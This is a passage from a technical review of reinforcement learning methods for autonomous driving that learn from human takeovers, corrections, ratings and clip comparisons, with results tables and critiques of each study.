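Suppose the learner has learned to pass a parked van on the left, close to oncoming traffic, and the mentor takes over and passes on the right. Wu and colleagues compared Hug-DRL with two simpler algorithms, also built on TD3, that would use this takeover differently.

HI-RL (human intervention reinforcement learning) only replaces the executed action. When passing on the right goes well, the critic raises the value of that action. The actor, however, is updated by following the slope of the critic's values at the actor's own current action, which is to pass on the left. Actions between left and right steer into the van and have very low values. Every small change from left towards right therefore lowers the value, so the actor keeps choosing left even after the critic has learned that right is better.

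IA-RL (intervention-aided reinforcement learning) adds an imitation loss with a fixed weight, which can pull the actor across that gap. It also stops the critic from influencing the actor on human-controlled steps, so the actor copies bad corrections as closely as good ones. Hug-DRL keeps both the imitation loss and the critic's influence on those steps.

The third use, found in both HI-RL and IA-RL, is to deduct a penalty from the reward when a takeover begins. The penalty teaches the learner to avoid situations that alarm the mentor but doesn't show it what to do in them. Wu and colleagues apply it only at the first step of a takeover, because that is the only step at which the mentor certainly thought something was wrong. The buffer stores the executed action, which at that step is already the mentor's. If the software stores the penalty with that action, as the description suggests, the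 critic lowers its value estimate for the mentor's first correction as well as for the driving that led to it. HACO avoids this by applying its takeover penalty to the action the learner proposed.

### What the Hug-DRL experiments found

The main comparison involved ten of the study's 40 participants, the licensed drivers who also compared continuous and intermittent guidance. Each trained all three human-guided methods on the same overtaking task without knowing which was which. The learner controlled only the steering, and every policy started with some supervised pre-training.

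The table combines this comparison with two others. In the second, fifteen new participants corrected an already trained policy for ten episodes, and the policy then drove twenty more without them. In the third, finished policies drove in five scenarios they had not trained on.

| Method | How the actor uses a takeover | Average reward in training | Reward after fine-tuning | Success in new scenarios |
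|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | no human | −1.139 | not tested | 84.6% |
| HI-RL | follows the critic | −0.813 | 0.19 | 76.9% |
| IA-RL | imitates with a fixed weight | −0.954 | 0.76 | 65.3% |
| Hug-DRL | does both, with a changing weight | −0.649 | 0.92 | 100% |

Hug-DRL needed 171 of the 500 training episodes to reach IA-RL's final average reward. Its lead over HI-RL in training reward is less certain, since the published means and standard deviations give a $p$-value of about 0.26. The methods differ more clearly in episode length. The car lasted an average of 93 steps with Hug-DRL, 83 with IA-RL, 76 with HI-RL and 44 with plain TD3. Some of TD3's deficit is misleading because the training figures for the other three include stretches that a person drove.

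The fine-tuning result fits the example of the van. All three methods earned about the same reward while people were helping. Once the help stopped, HI-RL lost most of that reward, as expected if its critic had learned from the corrections but its actor had not.

In the new scenarios, plain TD3 did better than both simpler human-guided methods. Wu and colleagues suggest that poor human actions had disrupted those learners' training experience. If so, using corrections badly is worse than not using them at all, which is the study's strongest argument for weighting them. But the percentages are consistent with each method having been tested on only 26 trips. Hug-DRL's lead over TD3 would then be four trips, which could be chance ($p\approx0.11$).

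### Interactive double deep Q-learning

*Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with HI-RL's actor by not using an actor. The car picks whichever of 33 steering angles, spaced two degrees apart, has the highest value. If the critic learns that passing the van on the right is better, the car does it, even if the angles in between are bad.

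Their method, iDDQN, uses a takeover to update two values together. It forms the weighted average

$$Q_{comb}=\lambda_h\,Q(s,a_h)+(1-\lambda_h)\,Q(s,a_n)$$

and moves it towards the critic's usual target. In the best version, $\lambda_h$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 80,000 steps, so that the human matters less and less.

This average assigns credit questionably. The car carries out the human's action, so the reward and the next state result from that action, but when $\lambda_h$ is 0.5, half of the adjustment goes to the action that the human rejected. If the learner was heading for a barrier and the human steered clear, the good outcome also raises the value of driving at the barrier. When $\lambda_h$ reaches 0, takeovers from earlier in training may still be in the buffer, and all of the adjustment from them goes to the rejected actions.

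On steps where no human intervenes, the printed formula sets the missing human value to zero but still multiplies the learner's value by $1-\lambda_h$. With $\lambda_h$ at 0.5, the learner's value would have to be twice its target, and it would double again at the step before. The software presumably drops the weighting on these steps. If it doesn't, the doubling would explain why a constant $\lambda_h$ of 0.5 did worst in training. Sygkounas and colleagues attribute that result to conflicts between the human's actions and the learner's.

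The car was trained in a residential area and tested on a coastal road, both simulated in AirSim. It drove at 32 to 40 km/h and could not brake. The human intervened on a schedule, once every 20,000 steps for a total of five times, rather than when the driving looked dangerous.

| Method | Reward per episode, residential area | Reward per episode, coastal road |
|---|---|---|
| iDDQN, $\lambda_h$ falling from 1 to 0 | 859 | 235 |
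| iDDQN, $\lambda_h=1$ | 812 | 157 |
| iDDQN, $\lambda_h=0.5$ | 695 | 82 |
| No human | 762 | 78 |
| Deep Q-learning from demonstrations | 784 | 139 |
| HG-DAgger | 110 | 36 |
| Behavioural cloning | 68 | 19 |

The methods with human input had only two training runs each, so the ranking in the residential area is uncertain. On the coastal road, the gap between 235 and 78 is large enough to suggest that human input helped the policy generalise. But an episode ended either with a crash or when the total passed 1,000, so with an average of 235, the best policy completed at most about a quarter of its trips there and may have completed none. Sygkounas and colleagues don't report a crash rate.

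### Estimating what would have happened without the human

If a human takes over and steers safely past a parked car, it's impossible to tell from the record whether the learner would have hit it. iDDQN comes with a separate tool that uses two networks to estimate this after training. One predicts the next camera image and reward from the current image and an action. The other predicts from two successive images whether the car has crashed.

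For each intervention, the software goes back to the moment the human took over and predicts what would have happened with the learner's action instead. The learner then chooses its next action from the predicted image, and the process repeats for four steps or until the second network predicts a crash. The software then compares the total predicted reward with the reward the human actually earned.

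By the estimate, the human did better than the learner would have in 94.2 per cent of cases. The evidence for this is thin. In the one example Sygkounas and colleagues illustrate, the human earned 2.22 and the learner's predicted total was 2.04, a gap of 0.18. The reward predictions were off by an average of 0.06 per step in the training environment, so over four steps the errors could add up to 0.24. The crash detector was right 93 per cent of the time in the residential area and 83 per cent on the coast. Four steps are also too few to reveal a manoeuvre that goes wrong slowly, and "better" means only a higher score on the hand-written reward.

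### Learning from the human first and the reward afterwards

C-HAC uses human corrections and the reward function at different stages of training. Li, Wang and colleagues found that adding the reward from the start can make training unstable, because proxy values and rewards measure different things. If the reward is added later, the policy risks losing what it learned from the human.

In the first stage, which lasts 50,000 steps, a live mentor trains a policy through the distributional proxy values described earlier. Meanwhile, a second critic, not yet used to choose actions, learns how much total reward that policy earns and how widely the total varies. The second stage begins when the spread predicted by the second critic is small enough and the learner has completed a minimum number of steps, among other conditions. The software copies the human-guided policy, freezes the original and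 trains the copy on the reward for another 950,000 steps without human involvement.

At every step of the second stage, both policies propose an action, and the second critic returns a mean and a standard deviation for each. With $r$ for the reward-trained copy and $g$ for the human-guided original, the software computes

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_r-Q_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The copy drives if $P$ exceeds 0.85, and otherwise the original does. Suppose the copy wants to overtake, with an expected return of 52, and the original wants to wait, with 50. If both standard deviations are 2, $P$ is 0.76 and the car waits. If both are 1, $P$ is 0.92 and the car overtakes.

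The word "confidence" somewhat overstates what this test measures. The standard deviation describes how much returns vary from trip to trip, for instance because of traffic. A critic can predict a narrow range of returns for an action it has rarely seen and still be wrong. $P$ therefore approximates the chance that one trip goes better than another more closely than it does the chance that overtaking is the better choice.

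Li, Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the combination can't do much worse than the human-guided policy:

$$J(\pi_b)\ge J(\pi_g)-(1-\beta)\,\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_{max}\,\Phi^{-1}(\delta)}{1-\gamma}.$$

$J$ is the expected return, $\beta$ measures how often the original drives, and $\sigma_{max}$ is an upper limit on the standard deviations. With the paper's setting of $\delta=0.15$, $\Phi^{-1}(\delta)$ is −1.04, so the formula implies an improvement that grows with $\sigma_{max}$. Since any number above the true standard deviations is a valid upper limit, one could prove an improvement of any size. The mistake is in the proof, which uses an upper limit on the difference between the policies as if it were a lower one. It is still reasonable to claim that the combination does no harm as long as the critic is right, because the copy drives only where the critic expects it to do better.

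Performance fell at the switch, so the critic was evidently inaccurate at that point. How far performance fell depended on how the software handed over control.

| Version | Fall in performance after the switch |
|---|---|
| Reward-trained copy always drives | 70% |
| The policy with the higher mean drives | 50% |
| Confidence test with a threshold of 0.85 | 20% |

Sharing control therefore reduced the fall by 20 percentage points, and asking for a clear margin reduced it by another 30. A temporary drop of 20 per cent is tolerable in a simulator, but on a road it would come when the mentor has stopped watching.

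The policy recovered, and the second stage raised its success rate in MetaDrive from 83 to 91 per cent and cut collisions from 0.31 to 0.16 per trip. The algorithm underlying C-HAC, trained for a million steps on the reward alone, reached a success rate of 77 per cent with 0.47 collisions per trip. It had about 7,400 collisions during training, while C-HAC had 176, about 140 of them in the long second stage.

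With a reward function, C-HAC outperformed its human teachers on some measures but not all. In 100 recorded trips, the human drivers reached their destination 97 per cent of the time, with an average return of 378 and 0.39 collisions per trip. C-HAC had a higher return, 393, and fewer collisions, but it reached its destination less often. In a congested scene that Li, Wang and colleagues illustrate, the first-stage policy slows down and waits, while the final one accelerates through a gap. Whether that counts as better driving depends on the reward function, which credits speed and progress but not giving way.

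### ParkingWorld and the rewound mistake

ParkingWorld determines what would have happened without the human by simulating it. A person first records a real car park with a handheld scanner. Software then uses 3D Gaussian splatting to turn the recording into a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, from which it can draw realistic camera images for any position of the car. A human operator makes corrections live, watching from above, setting speed and steering with a mouse and changing direction with a keyboard.

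Training starts from a policy that has already learned to park by reinforcement learning. It then proceeds as follows.

1. The simulator saves a checkpoint at the start of each attempt and whenever the operator hands back control.
2. If the policy collides, runs out of time or leaves the area, the simulator returns the car to the last checkpoint.
3. The operator parks the car from there, and may let the policy do part of the work.
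4. If the car ends up in the space, the software stores the failure and the correction together. If it doesn't, the operator tries again or discards the attempt.
5. When training draws on one of these pairs, it takes one step from the failure and one from the correction.

The policy learns from the reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, without an imitation term or labels. The critic learns from both a turn into the space that ended in a wall and one that ended between the lines. In HACO or Hug-DRL, the takeover would have prevented the collision, so the critic could not have learned from it.

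Yu and colleagues tested each method in 200 simulated trials, in the same five car parks they had used for training. The starting policy parked successfully in 68.5 per cent of trials and collided in 22 per cent. When the software stored human corrections in the conventional way, without pairing them with failures, the policy succeeded in 72 per cent and collided in 19 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. When the software paired the corrections with failures, the policy succeeded in 88 per cent and collided in 4 per cent. Most of the benefit in this task therefore came from how the software organised the corrections. A conventional route planner never collided but found a solution in only 55.5 per cent of trials.

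In 20 trials per method on a real car, ParkingWorld succeeded in 80 per cent and the conventional human-in-the-loop version in 65 per cent. The difference of three trials is too small to show that ParkingWorld is better, although it also did better in simulation.

Performance rose rapidly early in training, peaked, and then declined, though it stayed above the starting level. Yu and colleagues think the buffer had filled with situations in which the operator intervened, and that the policy had begun to copy the jerkiness of mouse and keyboard control. They expect a steering wheel and pedals to help. Stopping training at the peak would be simpler, but someone would have to test the policy often enough to notice the peak.

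## Late takeovers and the moments that led to them

HACO, PVP and most of the other methods described so far take their labels from the steps of a takeover, but people react after the mistake. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s starts to move into a gap that is too small, and the mentor takes over one second later. The mistake is then 20 metres behind the car and, at ten steps a second, ten steps back in the replay buffer. The learner may already be steering back into its lane, but PVP gives that action a value of −1 because the mentor interrupted it.

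PVP can even give the lane change a high value, because it passes the high value of the mentor's action back to the steps before the takeover, including the one where the learner caused the trouble. HACO's cosine cost removes most of the penalty for the correct recovery, but it doesn't identify the earlier mistake either.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that their human expert sometimes didn't react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect that mentors will come to trust the policy as it improves, and so wait longer before taking over.

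To measure the harm from late takeovers, the researchers trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of takeovers with short, medium and long delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, and failures roughly tripled from the shortest to the longest. The experiment isolates lateness from the other faults of human teachers, but the learner was a simulated humanoid robot and a program decided when to take over, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is in driving.

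### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) assume in *Learning from Interventions* that a mentor tolerates a range of driving and takes over only when the car leaves that range. The driving is therefore good enough while the mentor does nothing, and a takeover means something was wrong just before it. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), turns both kinds of information into constraints on a value function $Q$. Because $Q$ is a cost, the car chooses the action with the lowest value. $B$ is the highest cost that still counts as good enough.

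- For steps well before a takeover, or on a trip without one, $Q(s,a)\leq B$.
- For the last steps before a takeover, $Q(s,a)>B$.
- For the mentor's own steps, $Q(s,a_h)<Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$.

Training penalises each constraint violation in proportion to its size. If $B$ is 0, an action the mentor let pass adds a penalty of 0.4 when its cost is 0.4, and no penalty when its cost is −0.4. The penalties as printed leave a loophole, since a function that gives every action a cost of exactly $B$ incurs no penalty. Requiring a small margin on each constraint would close it.

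HG-DAgger lacks the second constraint. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, a longer account of the method, show that a policy trained only on recoveries can copy them perfectly and still drive badly, because nothing in its training discourages it from getting into situations that require them. A car could learn to drift towards the wall, swerve back as the expert would, and drift again.

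In a test of EIL with a live human expert, a real one-tenth-scale car had to take a sharp right-hand corner. It did so consistently without collisions after 1,120 steps, of which the expert controlled 311, or about a minute. HG-DAgger needed fewer steps, 560 in total with 223 under expert control, but the car weaved. After 24 training trips, the jerkiness of its steering was 0.0217, against 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. Most of HG-DAgger's training data consisted of abrupt recoveries, whereas EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the expert had not intervened. With behavioural cloning, the car still had collisions after 1,680 steps of human driving.

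One minute was enough partly because the car had little to learn. It chose among 64 ready-made manoeuvres, and its cost function had only five weights, for features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A neural network that drives from camera images would normally need far more correction.

EIL's weak point is how many steps before a takeover it labels as bad. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15, about three metres of driving. They based this on how far ahead the car planned, which was much longer than the expert's reaction time. They had also trained the expert to intervene consistently. With a less attentive expert, a mistake could lie 25 steps before the takeover, and EIL would label it as good enough. Labelling more steps as bad would catch the mistake, but it would also mislabel many harmless steps.

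### Asking the mentor how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), replaces the fixed window with the mentor's own rating of the delay on a four-level scale. The mentor can give the rating right after the takeover or once all the driving is finished.

1. The car has made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. The mistake will lead to a crash within ten steps, or the car has slowed substantially or missed a clear opportunity.
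3. The car will crash, or fail in some other way, unless the mentor acts at once.
4. The car has already crashed, or the mentor can no longer prevent it.

These levels describe how bad the situation was, not how many seconds the mentor waited. If a lorry swerves into the lane without warning, a mentor who reacts immediately may still have to answer 3. This suits the method, which assumes that a mentor takes over when the total error over the last $w$ steps exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$, and treats the answer as a rough measure of $\alpha$.

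Comparing stretches of driving then shows where the errors were. Suppose the mentor took over after one stretch at a tolerance of 3, and on another trip let a stretch of the same length pass at a tolerance of 2. The errors in the first stretch must have added up to more than 3, and those in the second to less than 2. If the mentor had taken over at a tolerance of 1 and let the other stretch pass at 3, the comparison would not show which stretch was worse, because at a tolerance of 3 the mentor might have let driving worse than the first stretch pass.

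LfDI trains a cost function $c(s,a)$ by preference learning, so that its totals over whole stretches agree with these comparisons. The function can learn which steps should have a high cost even though the mentor never labels individual steps before the takeover. Closing fast on a slower car occurs mostly before takeovers, so giving it a high cost helps distinguish those stretches from trips without a takeover. Giving a high cost to holding the lane behind a distant car doesn't help, because that occurs in both.

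The comparisons leave the costs rather loosely determined, so Zhu and colleagues added a second training signal. The software changes the mentor's recorded action by a random amount $\epsilon$ and trains the cost function to output the size of the change, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert$. The policy then minimises

$$c\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr)^2+\lVert\pi(s)-a_h\rVert^2,$$

plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. The first part applies in every recorded state, including those before a takeover, and the second only where the mentor was driving.

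Live human mentors supervised the driving tests, which used highway-env, a simple simulator that shows the road from above. Before each trip, Zhu and colleagues gave the mentor a target level of tolerance, which they raised as the policy improved, so some of the delay in taking over was deliberate. In the table, a failure means that the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side. A trip can also end in neither success nor failure.

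| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failures | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failures | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| Preference learning | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

For the preference-learning baseline, people chose between pairs of clips. Zhu and colleagues collected at least as many choices as there were takeovers, which came to 2,200 on the highway, 800 at the roundabout and 1,000 at the intersection. This baseline also learned from the takeovers, so a larger number of human judgements can't explain LfDI's advantage on the highway.

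EIL drove fastest on the highway but failed on every trip. Zhu and colleagues blame its assumption that driving without a takeover is good, which is wrong when the takeover comes late. They had tried different windows to help EIL, but labelling all of the last 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did labelling everything outside a short window as good.

The gain depended on the situation. At the intersection, where the car had to turn left across traffic, LfDI completed no more trips than HG-DAgger, and its failure rate was only about one standard deviation lower than EIL's. The simulator's other vehicles often crashed into each other there and blocked the road, which limited what any policy could achieve. LfDI had the most takeovers to learn from on the highway, over 2,200.

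When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mentor's answers with the target levels, LfDI's failure rate on the highway rose from 34 to 58 per cent. Asking the mentor is therefore worth the effort, though even with the rough target levels LfDI did better than the other methods. Part of LfDI's data came from unsupervised trips, on which the software recorded each failure as level 4. Without the data from those trips, the failure rate was 50 per cent.

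### Predicting where the mistake would have led

Cai and colleagues' Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), whose loss came up earlier, looks forward from the takeover. It works as follows.

1. Once a second, the software predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if it repeats the learner's current action, and draws this path on the mentor's screen.
2. If the path leads into a vehicle or off the road, the mentor takes over for those ten steps. Otherwise, the learner drives them.
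3. At each step of the takeover, the software predicts the next $L$ states that the car would have reached with the learner's action.
4. It records that the mentor's action is better than the learner's, both in the current state and in each of the predicted ones.

The ordering part of the loss covers all these comparisons, while the imitation part covers only the states in which the mentor drove. With $L=4$, each step of human driving provides five comparisons. If the mentor steers away when the car is four steps from a cone, the policy also learns to steer away at three, two and one steps, although the car never got that close.

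PPL reduces the delay by warning the mentor earlier, but it doesn't search for the mistake that made a takeover necessary. How much the warning helps depends on speed. At 40 km/h, the predicted path is about 11 metres long, and a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres. At 72 km/h, the path is 20 metres long but the car needs almost 29 metres to stop, so a stationary van could appear on the path too late for the car to avoid hitting it by braking. If the mentor still takes over late, when the learner is already steering back, PPL marks the correct recovery as worse in five states instead of one.

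The number of predicted states $L$ matters for a similar reason. The policy learns little about what comes after the takeover if $L is small, but if $L$ is large, the mentor's action may not suit the later states. For example, steering left is correct before a cone but wrong once the car is beside a van parked beyond it. In MetaDrive, the success rate rose as $L$ went from 2 to 4 and fell at larger values. With $L$ between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP after 15,000.

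Cai and colleagues also describe this trade-off in a theorem. It limits how much worse the learner can be than the mentor:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\bigl(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{pref}}+\delta_{dist}\bigr).$$

Here, $\epsilon$ is the error left after training, $\delta_{pref}$ measures how badly the copied actions fit the predicted states, and $\delta_{dist}$ measures how far the recorded states differ from those the learner visits. A longer horizon should raise $\delta_{pref}$ and lower $\delta_{dist}$. However, the definitions compare a finite list of recorded states and actions with continuous distributions. For steering and throttle, both terms therefore equal their maximum of 1 for any $L$. The theorem helps explain the idea, but the evidence for choosing $L=4$ comes from the experiment.

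In PPL's main comparison in MetaDrive, the mentors were five students with driving licences. The ablations and a second version of the comparison used a simulated human. Every method trained for 10,000 steps, except PPL with the simulated human, which trained for 6,000.

| Method | Steps a live mentor drove | Success rate, live mentor | Success rate, simulated human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 80% |
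| PVP | 4,900 | 46% | 56% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% | 49% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% | 41% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% | 33% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% | 36% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% | 11% |

The session with a live mentor lasted 12 minutes. PPL's large lead over PVP is in speed of learning. PVP reached 92 per cent with a gamepad after 40,000 steps in Peng and colleagues' experiments, and Cai and colleagues didn't train either method for that long.

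All seven methods did better with the simulated human than with live drivers, although the simulated human was the worse driver. By itself, it reached its destination in 83 per cent of trips, compared with 95 per cent for the live drivers. Timing may be part of the reason, because the simulated human took over immediately whenever the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow. A person may also contradict an earlier correction, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from lateness and how much from inconsistency.

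The ablations suggest that the rejected action matters as much as the mentor's. When PPL only imitated the mentor's action in the predicted states, without ranking it above the learner's, the success rate fell from 81 to 36 per cent. Imitating the mentor in the real states alone did slightly better, at 42 per cent. One plausible explanation is that a preference for turning left over going straight stays correct for longer than an exact steering angle does.

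The prediction can be crude. Cai and colleagues normally made it by running the simulator ahead, which no real car can do. When they instead used a simple formula for the car's motion and assumed that all other traffic stood still, the success rate fell from 81 to 78 per cent.

### Takeover logs and large driving models

Developers of large driving models now face the same timing problem with stored takeovers. They collect logs of takeovers and later fine-tune the model (train it further) on those logs. Nobody corrects the model while it learns, and the person who took over never sees whether the correction helped.

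Some logs come from programs rather than people. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that takes a camera image, writes a short sentence about what to do and then plans a path. The model drove in the CARLA simulator, and a rule-based program called PDM-Lite, which can read every vehicle's exact position from the simulator, took over for 2.5 seconds at a time. It did so when a collision was less than a second away, when the model failed to slow down behind another car for half a second, or when the model got stuck in traffic.

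The log contains no expert action for the moments before a takeover, because the expert program wasn't driving yet. Gao and colleagues therefore labelled the second before the takeover with words. If the program then braked to avoid a crash, they trained the model to write a warning to stop in the frames from that second, but did not train its planned path for those frames. They relied on the link between words and driving that the model had already learned in earlier training.

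In an ablation after one round of fine-tuning, these labels raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. The success rate was 68.0 per cent without the labels and 68.4 per cent with them, a difference of less than one route in a test of 220. The labels apparently made the car keep a greater distance without helping it finish more routes. After three rounds of collecting takeovers and fine-tuning, along with practice in reconstructed takeover scenes, the success rate was 73.7 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for the original model.

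The program's takeovers followed fixed rules, so this log can't show what to do about a distracted driver. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used logs from real drivers and safety testers in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each takeover left a recording of the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. After filtering, 11,162 recordings remained.

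A model that imitates a recorded takeover learns to brake when the driver braked, even if that was late. Ren and colleagues instead move the driver's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. At 20 m/s, a one-second shift makes the car start braking 20 metres sooner. But the shift also changes where a turn starts, so a turn that began at the right place may now cross a kerb. Some takeovers were also unnecessary, so they contain no needed correction to move earlier.

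For this reason, the shifted corrections are only candidates. The software adds the original model's 32 planned paths and random variations of them, and a second network scores them all. In ordinary driving, this network learns to favour the candidate closest to what the car actually did. In the six seconds before a takeover, it also learns to score the recorded path below the alternatives. The best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target only in those six seconds, and only if its score is higher by a clear margin. This happened in about a third of cases. When Ren and colleagues dropped both restrictions, the software replaced 78 per cent of the targets and the finished model did slightly worse.

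The original model got through 416 of 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeover logs, or 70.9 per cent. Fine-tuning it by direct imitation of the recordings raised this to 442 (75.3 per cent), and fine-tuning it with the full method raised it to 479 (81.6 per cent). In scenes where another vehicle cut in, direct imitation did slightly worse than the original model, at 84.9 per cent against 86.9, while the full method reached 92.7.

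The largest shifts seem to have mattered most. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.9 per cent, and adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5 per cent. If that result holds up, drivers often took over well after a correction would have helped, later than reaction time alone would explain. However, Ren and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the increase could be partly luck.

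The test also somewhat favours early braking. Surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, and the automated checks mainly cover collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs, so a model isn't penalised for the delay it causes by slowing down too readily. The original model scored 71 per cent even though every scene came from a drive on which somebody had taken over. Some of those drivers will have been correcting a wrong turn, which the checks don't count as a failure, but others probably interrupted a car that would have got through by itself.

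## Rating and comparing the policy's driving

A person can also teach the learner by rating what it has already done. A rating may be a score on a scale, a "good" or "bad", or a choice between two clips.

### Scores and live signals

Early systems collected this feedback while the learner was acting. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, learns to predict the score a person would give each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. If a trainer presses "good" whenever the car slows for a bend, TAMER learns that slowing there earns approval. It does not consider future scores, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken each action's consequences into account.

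Deep COACH, a neural-network version of an earlier method called COACH, interprets the same signal differently. Peng and colleagues point out that COACH treats it as an advantage, meaning how much better an action was than what the policy usually does. People tend to praise improvement and stop once good driving has become routine. If the software treated praise as a reward, a car that had learned to stay in its lane would seem to drive worse as the praise tapered off. When praise is an advantage, its absence means only that the car is driving as usual.

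Live signals still depend on timing. In an experiment outside driving, *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had ten people press a key to agree or disagree with the learner's last action, while ten others suggested its next one. They had half a second per step. A simulated car that takes ten actions a second would take five in that time, and the software would have to guess which one the person meant.

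### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare recorded clips instead. Their method runs as follows.

1. The policy acts, and the software picks pairs of clips from its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches a pair and chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or skips the pair as impossible to compare.
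3. A network called the reward model learns to give every step a reward, so that preferred clips have higher totals.
4. The policy trains on these rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces new behaviour to compare.

Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. If the modelled rewards add up to $R_1$ over the first clip and $R_2$ over the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

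$$P(1\succ2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

Suppose the car gives a cyclist plenty of room in the first clip, for a total reward of 2, and squeezes past in the second, for a total of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx7.39/10.11$, or about 73 per cent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if they prefer the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second, so an unexpected answer changes the rewards more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71. PPL's loss, described earlier, has the same form, with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the rewards.

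Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73 per cent. Comparing clips of equal length therefore can't show whether the reward for an ordinary second of driving is positive or negative. The sign matters a great deal for a car. If every step has a positive reward, the car can increase its total by dawdling, and if every step has a negative one, crashing early may give a higher total because it ends the trip. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero and removed early endings from their tasks. Anyone who trains a car on trips that end in a crash or an arrival has to choose the values of those endings separately.

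The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. Comparisons also worked much better in a test on simulated robots where a program supplied both the comparisons and exact scores, so human inconsistency wasn't the only problem with scores. In Atari games, neither comparisons nor scores had a consistent advantage.

One of those games was Enduro, in which the player overtakes other cars. A learner that explores at random rarely passes anyone, so it learns little from the game's score. Human raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing, and in a single run the policy trained on their choices outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's score. Christiano and colleagues also taught a policy to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them, which the game doesn't reward. The researchers made about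 1,300 comparisons themselves, and training took 4 million frames of play. The car stayed level with others for much of each episode but had trouble when the background changed.

### Asking drivers on a simulated highway

Raters' time is limited, so it helps to ask them only useful questions. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) did this in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, using highway-env, the simulator that Zhu and colleagues later used. They first trained value functions for many different preferences about speed, lane choice, acceleration and following distance. During a trip, the software offers the person a choice between two next actions, such as slowing down or moving right to overtake, and uses the answer to infer the person's likely preferences. The policy adapts immediately, without further training.

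Suppose a driver is equally likely to be cautious or impatient. A cautious driver values slowing down at 3 and overtaking at 1, and an impatient driver values them the other way round. If the car doesn't ask which the driver prefers, it can expect a value of 2 from either action. If it asks and the driver chooses overtaking, the Bradley-Terry formula raises the probability of impatience to 88 per cent, and the expected value of overtaking rises to $0.88\times3+0.12\times1\approx2.76$. Choosing to slow down is just as informative, so the question is worth the difference, about 0.76. The software asks a question only if its value exceeds a threshold. Taken literally, the paper's formula gives every question a value of zero, because it picks the best action for each type of driver before averaging over the types. The example follows the paper's written description, which averages before picking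 the action.

Myers and colleagues tested the method with a simulated human and then with 22 live participants, who took part through a web page. Each participant answered questions about five trips per method, with the methods in random order, and rated each method from 1 to 7. The table's speed figures include only participants who cared more about their preferred speed than about their preferred lane.

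| How the software chose questions | Questions asked | Deviation from preferred speed | "The car drove in the way I wanted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer | 8.2 | 7.9% | 5.4 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 14.7% | 4.7 |
| At random | 8.8 | 11.3% | 4.3 |

Most of the uncertainty method's questions repeated the one it had asked a step earlier. Ratings for the first two methods did not differ statistically significantly, but participants found the first method's questions significantly better timed. The study measured how well the car's driving matched people's preferences and has no crash figures for the live sessions.

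### Learning an aggressive style

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly recorded driving as its human feedback. Its system, TrajHF, plans a car's path for the next four seconds. To teach it an aggressive style, the team collected 4,489 clips of people driving that way. Sorting logged takeovers into groups such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative" helped the team find suitable scenes.

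For each scene, TrajHF proposes eight paths. A path gets a higher reward the closer it is to the recorded human path, with the average distance and the distance at the end weighted equally. Training then makes the paths with above-average rewards more likely. TrajHF does not train a reward model on comparisons.

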